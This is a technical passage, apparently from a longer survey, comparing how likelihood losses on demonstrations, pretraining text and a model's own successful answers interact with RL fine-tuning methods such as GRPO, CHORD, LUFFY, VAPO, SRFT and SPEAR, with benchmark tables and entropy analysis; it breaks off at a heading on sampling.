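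The gradients of GRPO and NFT begin to differ once the samples are old. For a token in a correct answer at a ratio of 1.4, GRPO's gradient is zero, while NFT's positive term still raises the log-probability at full strength, as an added likelihood loss does. For a token in a wrong answer, GRPO's gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. With $p=0.5$ and a ratio of 0.6, NFT still lowers the token's probability, and its gradient with respect to the ratio is 71% as large as at a ratio of 1. NFT is therefore a test of what happens when no hard clip limits the likelihood of correct answers, although its loss on wrong answers still pushes in the opposite direction.

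Chen and colleagues ran that test with 16 gradient steps on each set of samples, and the equivalence proof covers only the first step. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, NFT averaged 51.7% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for GRPO and 51.2% for DAPO, a GRPO variant with a wider upper clip and several other changes. On a 32-billion-parameter model, NFT scored 59.2% and DAPO 59.9%. Removing the hard clip on correct answers evidently did not reduce accuracy much in these runs.

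Results did depend on the prompt weights and on how the loss treated wrong answers. Giving hard prompts more weight, by either $1-p$ or $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, worked better than weighting all prompts equally. Lowering the floor toward zero, which punishes wrong answers much more severely when their probability rises, made the model worse, and Chen and colleagues settled on a floor of 1.

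## Likelihood terms on pretraining text and demonstrations

When people or another model wrote the chosen text, the target of the likelihood loss stays fixed during training. For a single choice of next token, the loss pushes the logit of token $a$ by

$$q_a-\pi_\theta(a)$$

where $q_a$ is the share of the time that the text uses $a$ at that point. Suppose two phrasings earn the same reward and the text uses the first one 70% of the time. A policy at 50–50 gets a push of +0.2 toward the first phrasing, while a policy that has drifted to 90–10 gets a push of −0.2 away from it. With the model's own fresh answers, all of them correct, the average push would be zero in both cases.

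A fixed target therefore breaks the loop, but it preserves variety only if the text is varied. If the text contains only one phrasing, $q_a$ is 1 and the loss keeps raising that phrasing's probability until the policy always uses it.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT, combined reinforcement learning with a likelihood loss on pretraining text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers, trained a reward model on the labelers' rankings of outputs, and then used PPO to raise the reward model's score. This process left the models worse than GPT-3 on some public language benchmarks. To repair the losses, they added the likelihood of pretraining text to the objective, a method they called PPO-ptx:

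$$J=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after training on demonstrations, and $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the KL penalty, and $\gamma$ weights the added likelihood term. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary PPO, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of the added loss.

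Ouyang and colleagues report that the pretraining term greatly reduced the declines in benchmark performance, while labelers' preference for the outputs hardly changed. They also found that PPO-ptx, which includes this term, did slightly worse at larger model sizes on prompts that customers had sent to the older GPT-3 models. The smallest PPO-ptx model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the other PPO models were more truthful than GPT-3. These results are evidence about forgotten skills and human preference, but they don't show how the term affects the variety of a model's answers.

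Increasing the KL penalty is not equivalent to adding the pretraining term, because the two act on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ on the policy's own responses to customer prompts, and its stated purpose was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Raising $\beta$ opposes the changes in those responses that earn reward. Even a very large $\beta$ would only return the model to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, which may already have lost some of GPT-3's abilities. The pretraining term acts on general text and pulls the model toward GPT-3's pretraining distribution.

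*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes the first generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, makes a weaker case for the term. The models' PPO training also included pretraining text, along with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. With the reward model used there, the KL penalty was enough to counter declines on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though the report doesn't extend this finding to code and maths. The weight on pretraining text also had to be chosen carefully, because too large a value kept the model from learning what the reward model scored highly, while too small a value did little to reduce the declines.

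### Demonstrations with a changing weight

In reasoning tasks, the fixed text is usually worked solutions from a stronger model, which can differ greatly from the trained model's own writing. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1. These solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while the model's own answers averaged 659.

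Simply adding the reinforcement-learning and likelihood losses can give worse results than using either alone. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each prompt, the combination used seven of the model's own answers for the reinforcement-learning loss and one DeepSeek-R1 solution for the likelihood loss, while reinforcement learning alone used eight of the model's own answers. The combination averaged 40.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 44.1% for training on the demonstrations alone. On three benchmarks outside maths, the combination scored 46.0% and reinforcement learning alone scored 57.3%. Yan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rigid imitation of the long solutions, which also increased the computation needed for sampling.

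Zhang and colleagues' method, CHORD, reduces the weight on demonstrations as training proceeds:

$$L=(1-\mu)L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu L_{\text{SFT}}$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which is the likelihood loss on demonstrations. Dividing the whole loss by $1-\mu$ gives the added loss a weight of $\lambda=\mu/(1-\mu)$. In the main schedule, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps and then stays there, so $\lambda$ falls from 9 to about 0.05.

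The schedule is based on a pattern that Zhang and colleagues saw when they trained on demonstrations alone. Accuracy first fell as the demonstrations disrupted the model's usual way of answering, then rose above its starting level as the model adapted, and finally slipped as the model overfitted. The weight therefore starts high so that the model can adapt to the demonstrations, then drops to limit overfitting.

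Every fixed weight tested did worse than this schedule. A fixed $\mu$ of 0.02 gave no significant improvement over GRPO alone, and values of 0.1 and 0.5 performed worse than 0.02. Setting $\mu$ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero once the reward passed the threshold, could work well but needed heavy tuning.

A second version of CHORD keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the likelihood loss on each demonstration token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability under the model. Tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 then contribute little. The table gives scores on two competition-maths benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

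| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Mean length of maths answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT model, then GRPO | 58.4 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, $\mu=0.1$ with token weights | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

With the decaying weight, the model came to write answers almost exactly as long as DeepSeek-R1's. It gained on competition maths but scored below GRPO alone on MMLU-Pro. The token-weighted version kept its answers much shorter and had the best MMLU-Pro score. GRPO alone had no access to the 5,000 demonstrations, so the fairer comparison is with the model trained first on demonstrations and then with GRPO. CHORD beat that model on AMC by 2.4 points with the decaying weight and by 4.1 with token weights.

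Methods that relied more on imitation gained more when the demonstrations came from a model closer in style to the one being trained.

### Demonstrations in the sampled group

Yan and colleagues avoid choosing a separate weight for the demonstrations. Their method, LUFFY, puts one DeepSeek-R1 solution into a group with seven of the model's own answers and computes advantages over all eight. Their experiments subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If $c$ of the model's seven answers are correct, the mean is $(1+c)/8$, so the demonstration's advantage is

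$$1-\frac{1+c}{8}=\frac{7-c}{8}$$

This is 0.875 when the model always fails, 0.375 when it succeeds four times, and zero when it always succeeds. The weight on each prompt's demonstration falls as the model improves on that prompt. SRFT, another 2025 method, combines such mixed groups with a likelihood loss.

The demonstration also supplies a gradient when all the model's own answers to a prompt fail, a case in which ordinary GRPO has none. Each of the seven failures then gets an advantage of −0.125. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on a hard set of maths problems. The training reward collapsed to zero with reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily with LUFFY.

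On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on the six maths benchmarks, 4.6 points more than reinforcement learning alone and 10.0 more than training on the plain sum of losses. Outside maths it scored 57.8%, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. Zhang and colleagues tested LUFFY on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 20,000 training examples instead of the original 45,000. It beat GRPO by 5.8 points on AIME 2025 but by only 0.7 on AMC.

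### Token weights and entropy

LUFFY weights tokens differently from a likelihood loss. It keeps the probability ratio from the clipped objective but sets the denominator, DeepSeek-R1's probability for the token, to 1. This avoids having to recompute that probability or reconcile the two models' tokenizations. The ratio is then $p$, the trained model's probability for the token, so the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability is proportional to $p$.

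This version of the method learned quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed much faster than under reinforcement learning alone, and its validation score soon levelled off. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the model reinforced the demonstration tokens it already found likely and neglected the unfamiliar ones. They therefore replaced $p$ with

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

which changes the multiplier on the log-probability gradient from $p$ to $0.1\,p/(p+0.1)^2$. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduced LUFFY as a baseline, settled on the same constant of 0.1 after also trying 0.01 and 0.2.

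The next table compares the multipliers, calculated from the formulas. It leaves out the advantage in LUFFY and the overall weight $\mu$ in CHORD.

| Token's current probability | Plain likelihood loss | LUFFY with $p$ | LUFFY with $f(p)$ | CHORD with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

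Under the unmodified ratio, a token with probability 0.90 gets 90 times the multiplier of one with probability 0.01. LUFFY's replacement for the ratio makes the two multipliers nearly equal. CHORD's token weights are largest for tokens with mid-range probabilities.

Although the demonstrations are fixed, the unmodified ratio restores part of the feedback loop through the weights. A demonstration token that becomes more likely gets a larger multiplier, which helps make it more likely still. This resembles the self-reinforcing update that *CGL* derives for plain GRPO, but it reinforces only tokens that appear in the demonstrations.

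The choice of multiplier can reverse the effect on entropy. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the plain likelihood loss on DeepSeek-R1 solutions made entropy rise sharply, because it strongly increased the probability of tokens that had been unlikely under the model. Multiplying the same loss by $p$ made entropy collapse compared with GRPO alone. CHORD's token weights avoided both extremes. LUFFY with $f(p)$ kept entropy higher throughout training than reinforcement learning alone, which brought entropy to nearly zero after about 200 steps. Entropy is only a rough guide to mode collapse, so these curves are indirect evidence about it.

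### A sweep over nine weights

In the Stanford course project *Granularity-Aware Off-Policy Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Expert Demonstrations*, Jian, Ramkumar and Song varied the weight of an added demonstration loss more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They sorted 393 correct solutions from DeepSeek-V3 by number of reasoning steps into coarse, medium and fine styles, which averaged about 2, 5 and 14 steps respectively.

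They trained one model for each combination of style and weight, with nine weights from 0.05 to 0.9, plus a baseline with no demonstrations. For the reinforcement-learning part, they used REINFORCE-Leave-One-Out, which subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers in its group. The sweep therefore tests the added loss itself, but alongside a different objective from PPO's or GRPO's.

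The weight had little effect on accuracy. Pass@1 ranged from 0.504 to 0.641, against a baseline of 0.605, with no consistent trend for any demonstration style. The weight had a much larger effect on the form of the answers. At low weights, around 65% of responses gave more than one final answer, sometimes replacing a correct expression with a wrong one. This share fell to nearly zero once the weight reached 0.15 for coarse and medium demonstrations, and 0.4 for fine ones. Jian and colleagues suggest that the fine demonstrations needed more weight because they contain several attempts and revisions, which resemble giving more than one final answer.

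Most of the extra answers did not hurt accuracy, which helps explain why it stayed flat. Only about 3% of baseline responses contained a correct answer followed by a wrong final one, so removing all of these cases could raise pass@1 by at most about 0.03.

The pass@16 results hint faintly at narrowing, but the difference could easily be chance. Averaged over the three styles, pass@16 fell from 0.76 at the two lowest weights to 0.72 at the three highest, a difference of two puzzles out of 50, while pass@1 rose from 0.60 to 0.61.

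The evaluation used only those 50 prompts, with 16 samples each, and one training run per setting. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline's pass@1 runs from 0.49 to 0.72 and includes every other setting's result. The evaluation could therefore have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

Response length may account for some of the drop in multiple answers, because a shorter response has less room for a second one. Demonstrations with more steps were also longer (correlation 0.89), and average responses shrank from about 500 words to 220 at the same weights where multiple answers disappeared. Jian and colleagues therefore compared only responses of 460 to 540 words. The share of these with multiple answers fell from 0.60 with no demonstrations to 0.35 at a weight of 0.2 and almost zero at 0.4 or more, which suggests that shorter output explains only part of the change. They also tried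 to shorten responses without demonstrations by penalising length, but the only run that finished still averaged 503 words, so it couldn't show whether shortening alone reduces multiple answers.

### One reference answer per prompt

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, compared the variety of answers after supervised fine-tuning and after GRPO. The supervised runs trained on one correct solution per problem, generated by LLaMA-3.3-70B. They used no reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about training on fixed correct answers alone, whereas an added loss would influence the model alongside the reward objective. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark. Answer entropy measures how widely the model's final answers vary over repeated samples.

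| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| Supervised, one solution per problem | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |
| Trajectory-Mixed Supervision | 62.8% | 74.0% | 1.28 |

Some fall in answer entropy is welcome, because a maths problem usually has one right final answer and a more accurate model gives it more often. Higher accuracy can't explain much of the entropy gap between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, though, since their pass@1 scores were only 1.1 points apart. The supervised model repeated itself more, including when it was wrong. A hundred attempts raised its score by only 3.6 points over a single attempt, compared with 10.4 for GRPO. Training on a fixed target can therefore leave a model with less varied answers than training on its own samples. The supervised model's pass@100 was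 still 4 points higher than the original model's, so the loss of variety did not reduce the share of problems it could solve within 100 attempts.

Khan and colleagues propose Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), which keeps the likelihood loss but varies its targets. The trainer saves ten checkpoints during an ordinary supervised run and samples an answer to each problem from every checkpoint. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on these answers, with the reference solution as the target a quarter of the time. No verifier filters the answers. This brought variety close to GRPO's level (last row of the table), so the likelihood loss by itself evidently doesn't force the narrowing that occurred with one solution per problem. But TMS's targets are both more numerous and closer to the model's own writing, and these results don't separate the effects of these two differences.

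Closeness does matter for forgetting, the problem PPO-ptx was meant to fix. Supervised fine-tuning on MATH lowered the original model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training task, from 66.9% to below 50%, while GRPO and TMS caused little loss in Khan and colleagues' main comparison. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. It also found that supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

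*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's current samples rather than to the KL penalty. In supervised training, samples taken only from the initial model weren't enough to prevent forgetting, but refreshing the samples at every epoch reduced it substantially.

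## Likelihood terms on the model's own successful answers

Reinforcement learning already samples answers from the model, so a loss on the successful ones needs no outside demonstrations. But the model changes during training, so the loss needs a rule for how long to keep each answer and how strongly to reinforce it.

### Self-imitation learning

*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh et al., 2018) introduced this kind of loss for agents that play video games and control simulated robots. The paper added the loss to A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that trains a policy and a value model together and normally discards each stretch of play after one update.

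Their version stores past play in a replay buffer. Each entry holds a situation $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took, and the return $R$, which is the total reward from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less. The training program draws entries from the buffer and minimises two losses:

$$L_{\text{policy}}=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(R-V(s)\big)_+,\qquad L_{\text{value}}=\tfrac12\big(R-V(s)\big)_+^2$$

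$V(s)$ is the value model's estimate of the return, and $(z)_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The agent therefore imitates an action only if the return was higher than the estimate, and failures with a return below the estimate have no effect. If $V(s)$ is 0.1 and the return was 1, the likelihood loss has a weight of 0.9. The value loss then raises the estimate, and once it reaches 0.8, the same entry has a weight of 0.2. The program also draws entries with a large gap between return and estimate more often.

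The method helps most when reward is rare. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. Suppose random play finds the key in one episode out of 100 and, once it has the key, opens the door one time in 100. Random play then opens the door about once in 10,000 episodes. If the agent learns from its few successes to fetch the key every time, it opens the door about once in 100 episodes. Oh and colleagues designed the algorithm to test the idea that exploiting past successes can indirectly drive exploration. It improved A2C on several Atari games in which reward is hard to find.

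In the Atari settings listed in Oh and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2018), each iteration adds 80 new steps of play and trains on 2,048 steps replayed from a buffer of 100,000. A replayed step can therefore be about 1,250 iterations old. If the program drew steps uniformly, it would use each one about 26 times before dropping it.

Algorithms that learn from old data usually multiply each example by an importance weight, the same ratio of new to old probability that PPO clips. Self-imitation learning omits this weight on the grounds that the best policy should do at least as well as any past one, so a high past return is worth copying whichever policy produced it. This argument is secure only when the same actions always lead to the same result. When results are partly random, a single return can exceed the expected return of any policy.

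Oh and colleagues also tried the same replay in ACER, which uses importance weights, and it did worse than plain A2C. They suspected that the weights had reduced the influence of good experiences that the current policy had become unlikely to repeat.

### VAPO's positive-example loss

The language-model recipe VAPO takes its positive-example loss from self-imitation learning but has no replay buffer. It computes the loss on the correct answers in the current batch and gives every token in them the same weight, regardless of the value model's prediction. With rewards of 0 and 1, Oh and colleagues' rule would weight a correct answer by $1-V$, where $V$ is the predicted probability of success. If $V$ is 0.9, that weight is 0.1, while VAPO still applies the full loss.

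*VAPO* justifies the loss by the difficulty of finding correct answers. On hard problems most samples are wrong, and lowering the probability of wrong answers one at a time is an inefficient way to reach a right one. Because a correct answer may take many samples to find, the recipe uses it twice, once in the clipped loss and once in the likelihood loss. The likelihood loss has a weight of 0.1, which the experiments compare only with a weight of zero.

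Those experiments trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B without demonstrations and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. The full recipe adds seven modifications to PPO. The table gives the score after removing each one individually.

| Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without group sampling (16 answers per prompt) | 55 |
| Without the positive-example loss | 54 |
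| Without token-level averaging of the loss | 53 |
| Without the wider upper clip | 46 |
| Without length-dependent advantage estimates | 45 |
| Without separate advantage settings for policy and value model | 33 |
| Without pretraining the value model | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

*VAPO* reports one of the few direct tests of an added likelihood loss on a model's own successful answers. Removing this positive-example loss lowered the score by 6 points, or just under two problems out of 30. That difference is larger than the variation between three runs of the full recipe, which all peaked at 60 to 61, but *VAPO* doesn't report repeated runs without the loss.

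The ablation measures the loss's 6-point gain with the other six modifications in place. The drops from removing each of the seven modifications alone sum to 123 points, but the full recipe beats plain PPO by only 55, so their effects must depend heavily on each other. The loss might therefore add more or less without the other six. A larger learning rate might also produce part of the same gain without the loss, since on fresh samples the added loss acts much like a larger step, but the ablation has no run that tests this.

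VAPO's entropy was lower than DAPO's late in training. *VAPO* says that low entropy may hinder exploration but makes training more stable, and it judges the harm to the final score to be minimal. The comparison doesn't show that the positive-example loss lowered the entropy, because DAPO has no value model and differs from VAPO in several other ways. For the run without the loss, the ablation table gives only the score, not the entropy.

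The average score also can't show whether the model's answers became less varied, and *VAPO* doesn't report pass@k. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask whether the loss might over-exploit the first solutions the model finds, but they don't test this.

### Entropy-based weights in SRFT

Supervised Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (SRFT) combines a loss on the model's own correct answers with losses on demonstrations, and varies the loss weights according to the policy's entropy. Fu, Chen and colleagues (*SRFT*, 2025) developed it after finding that a model trained with reinforcement learning had very low entropy and learned poorly from demonstrations afterwards. Supervised training after reinforcement learning lowered their model's average maths score from 49.4% to 37.4%.

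The total loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{SRFT}}=w_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{NLL}}^{\text{demo}}+L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}}+w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

$L_{\text{NLL}}^{\text{demo}}$ is the likelihood loss on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. $L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}}$ puts the same solutions into the sampled group and computes advantages for them, as LUFFY does. The last two parts cover the model's own answers: one raises the probability of correct answers $y^+$ and the other lowers the probability of wrong answers $y^-$. The weights depend on the entropy $H$:

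$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H},\qquad w_{\text{RL}}=0.1\,e^{H}$$

| Entropy (nats) | Weight on demonstrations | Weight on own correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 2.3 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The weight on demonstrations is small when the model is uncertain, because Fu and colleagues expect unfamiliar text to disrupt such a model most. The weight on the model's own correct answers is instead larger when the model is uncertain and shrinks as the policy becomes more concentrated. This weakens the loss that reinforces the model's own successes, which should slow further concentration. The weight can't fall below 0.1, however, so the loss never stops reinforcing those successes entirely.

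VAPO adds a likelihood loss to a complete PPO objective. SRFT instead splits a simple reward objective, with rewards of 1 and −1, into its positive and negative halves and reweights the positive half. At any entropy below 2.3 nats, this gives correct answers less weight than they have in the original objective.

The average effect of this reweighting on fresh samples can be worked out from the earlier result that the scores of correct answers add up to $\nabla p$. Since the scores of all answers average to zero, those of wrong answers add up to $-\nabla p$, and lowering their probability pushes along $+\nabla p$. The two halves together give

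$$w_{\text{RL}}\nabla p+\nabla p=(1+w_{\text{RL}})\,\nabla p$$

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 therefore increases the average push from $1.1\,\nabla p$ to $2\,\nabla p$ without changing its direction. Sampling noise increases more. On prompts where every answer is correct, the accidental push toward the more frequent phrasing becomes ten times as strong.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps on 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions, sampling eight answers per prompt. The table compares SRFT with other methods of training on the same problems.

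| Training | Average of five maths benchmarks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Supervised, on demonstrations | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| LUFFY | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| SRFT | 59.5 | 62.5 |

The text and the ablation table give SRFT's maths average as 59.1 because they use a lower score for one benchmark, AMC (72.2 instead of 74.3). With either average, SRFT beats LUFFY, which learns from the same demonstrations, by about 4 points. This compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss on the model's own correct answers.

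The ablations vary the two weights but never remove a loss. Fixing $w_{\text{RL}}$ at 1 reduced the maths average from 59.1 to 56.2, and fixing $w_{\text{SFT}}$ at 1 reduced it to 55.1. If the policy's entropy stayed below 2.3 nats, fixing $w_{\text{RL}}$ at 1 gave the model's own correct answers more weight than SRFT normally does, so the drop to 56.2 is modest evidence against reinforcing them more strongly in this set-up. The drop could come from the stronger sampling noise, or from a changed balance between the model's own answers and the demonstrations. None of the ablations used a constant weight of 0.1 or 0.2, which would have tested whether the weight needs to follow entropy at all.

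During training, entropy was steadier under SRFT than under reinforcement learning alone, where it fell quickly. Fu and colleagues credit SRFT's entropy-based weights. The demonstrations are another possible cause, since Zhang and colleagues found that a plain likelihood loss on DeepSeek-R1 solutions raises entropy by itself.

Fu and colleagues also report that training on the sum of the supervised and reinforcement-learning losses beat reinforcement learning alone. Yan and colleagues got the opposite result with the same base model and the same source of problems, so the outcome must depend on implementation details.

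### SPEAR, step by step

SPEAR is a replay method that a Tencent group designed for language-model agents, which complete a task over many turns by calling tools. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop), and competition maths with a code interpreter. They call the record of one complete attempt a trajectory. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for correct formatting and, early in training, up to 1 for calling tools.

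Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent makes several attempts at each task (8 or 16, depending on the benchmark), and the program computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.
2. The program saves the group's mean reward in a list of up to 10,240 recent values.
3. If the replay buffer holds fewer than 2,048 entries, the program adds the attempts with a positive advantage and makes an ordinary GRPO update.
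4. Once the buffer is full, the program computes a new advantage for each stored attempt, $\tilde A=R-P_{50}$, where $R$ is the attempt's reward and $P_{50}$ is the median of the saved mean rewards. It deletes attempts for which $\tilde A$ isn't positive.
5. It drops up to 2% of the tokens from the replay loss, chosen at random from those with an unusually high covariance, the measure described below.
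6. It updates the model on the GRPO objective for the new batch plus the replay objective, then empties the buffer.

The combined objective in the last step is

$$J_{\text{total}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma J_{\text{replay}},\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

for training step $t$ up to $T$, after which $\gamma$ stays at 1. With $T=200$, the setting for WebShop, $\gamma$ is 0.15 at step 50 and 0.5 at step 100. Early successes are few and often crude, so the low starting weight keeps the model from fixing on them.

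#### The median baseline

The median plays the role that the value estimate plays in self-imitation learning. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds on a hard task and seven of eight succeed on an easy one. Leaving out the small extra rewards, the group means are −0.75 and +0.75, so a success has an original advantage of 1.75 on the hard task and 0.25 on the easy one. If the median of recent group means is 0.25, both successes get a new advantage of 0.75. The replay loss therefore doesn't favour rare successes. As the agent improves and the median rises, the advantage of every stored success shrinks.

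If only success were rewarded, the median test would seldom delete a success. A success's new advantage falls to zero only if the median is 1, which requires full success in at least half of the recent groups. The test matters more when the reward includes tool calls. In a group where every attempt fails and the average reward is −0.7, an attempt with eight tool calls earns −0.2 (−1 plus 0.1 per call), so its advantage is +0.5. This failed attempt enters the buffer and stays there as long as the median is below −0.2. Qin and colleagues accept such cases deliberately, because filtering on advantage lets attempts with negative reward contribute. SPEAR therefore imitates attempts that scored better than the recent norm, which early in training need not be successes.

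#### The two kinds of clipping

SPEAR's replay objective keeps PPO's clip, with an upper limit of 1.28 on the probability ratio, whereas VAPO's likelihood loss has no limit.

Covariance clipping removes tokens from the replay loss altogether. For each token the program computes

$$\big(\log\pi_\theta(\text{token})-\text{mean}\big)\times\big(\tilde A-\text{mean}\big)$$

where the means are averages over the group. The product is large for a token that is already likely and belongs to an attempt with a high advantage. Raising the probability of such tokens lowers entropy the most, because it concentrates probability where most of it already is.

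### What replay added in the SPEAR experiments

Qin and colleagues first tried plain replay, as in the original self-imitation method, on Qwen2.5-32B with a code interpreter. Entropy collapsed, and the model overfitted to its few early successes, most of which made little use of the tool. It never switched to reasoning with code. With SPEAR's version of replay, the model kept exploring and improved steadily on AIME 2025. The two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison shows that the safeguards work in combination but not which one prevented the collapse. The collapse under plain replay is still direct evidence that an added loss on a model's own successes can reduce entropy sharply.

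Entropy isn't always lower with replay than without it. For most tasks and model sizes, entropy didn't settle in the baseline runs and was steadier with SPEAR. With 1.5-billion-parameter models on ALFWorld and WebShop, entropy was sometimes higher with SPEAR than without, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the reward for tool calls.

That reward also accounts for part of SPEAR's gains, so the next table separates its effect from that of replay. The baseline is GRPO for ALFWorld and WebShop, and Dr.BoT for AIME. Dr.BoT is a version of GRPO with many common improvements, such as a wider upper clip and no KL penalty. Scores are percentages. The AIME rows are from the runs that allowed responses of about 32,000 tokens.

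| Model and task | Baseline | With replay | With replay and tool-call reward (SPEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.5 |

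For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replay alone accounts for 17.4 of the 20.7 points gained on WebShop but only 4.5 of the 16.1 gained on ALFWorld. The table omits the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld results because the published figures for replay alone appear to contain a copying error. They match the smaller model's figures under a different algorithm on every subtask.

In maths, replay alone raised the AIME 2025 score and lowered the AIME 2024 score, both in the main comparison and in the two pairs of runs with a shorter response limit. Qin and colleagues suggest that imitating attempts with many tool calls made the model take more and more turns, which destabilised training. If so, replay amplified an incidental feature of successful attempts. The drops on AIME 2024 are only 0.1 to 1.2 points, so they could also be chance.

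SPEAR's gains were smaller over a stronger baseline. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop success rate by 18.5 points over plain GRPO, to 84.6%, but by only 4.3 points over Dr.BoT, to 84.8%. Ordinary improvements to GRPO could evidently provide much of the benefit of replay on this task.

Further runs on WebShop varied one safeguard at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter model and Dr.BoT:

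- Enlarging the replay buffer helped at first and then hurt, because older attempts match the current policy less well and a larger buffer takes longer to fill.
- Switching off the median baseline, so that stored attempts kept their original advantages, gave worse results.
- Dropping between 0.02% and 2% of tokens by covariance worked well, while dropping more weakened the effect of replay.
- Raising the replay weight to 1 too early led the model to overfit its first attempts.

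These runs compare task performance, so they are evidence that each safeguard raises the score, but they don't show how much each one helps keep entropy up.

### Fresh and replayed successes compared

The four methods differ in where the successful answers come from, how much weight each answer gets, and whether anything limits the increase in a single token's probability.

| Method | Successes used | Weight on a success | Limit on a token's rise |
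|---|---|---|---|
| Self-imitation learning | Buffer of 100,000 steps | Return minus value estimate | None |
| VAPO | Current batch | Total weight of 0.1, shared equally among tokens | None |
| SRFT | Current batch | $0.1\,e^{H}$ | None |
| SPEAR | Buffer that fills in two or three training steps | $\gamma$ times reward minus median | Ratio of 1.28 |

#### Sampling

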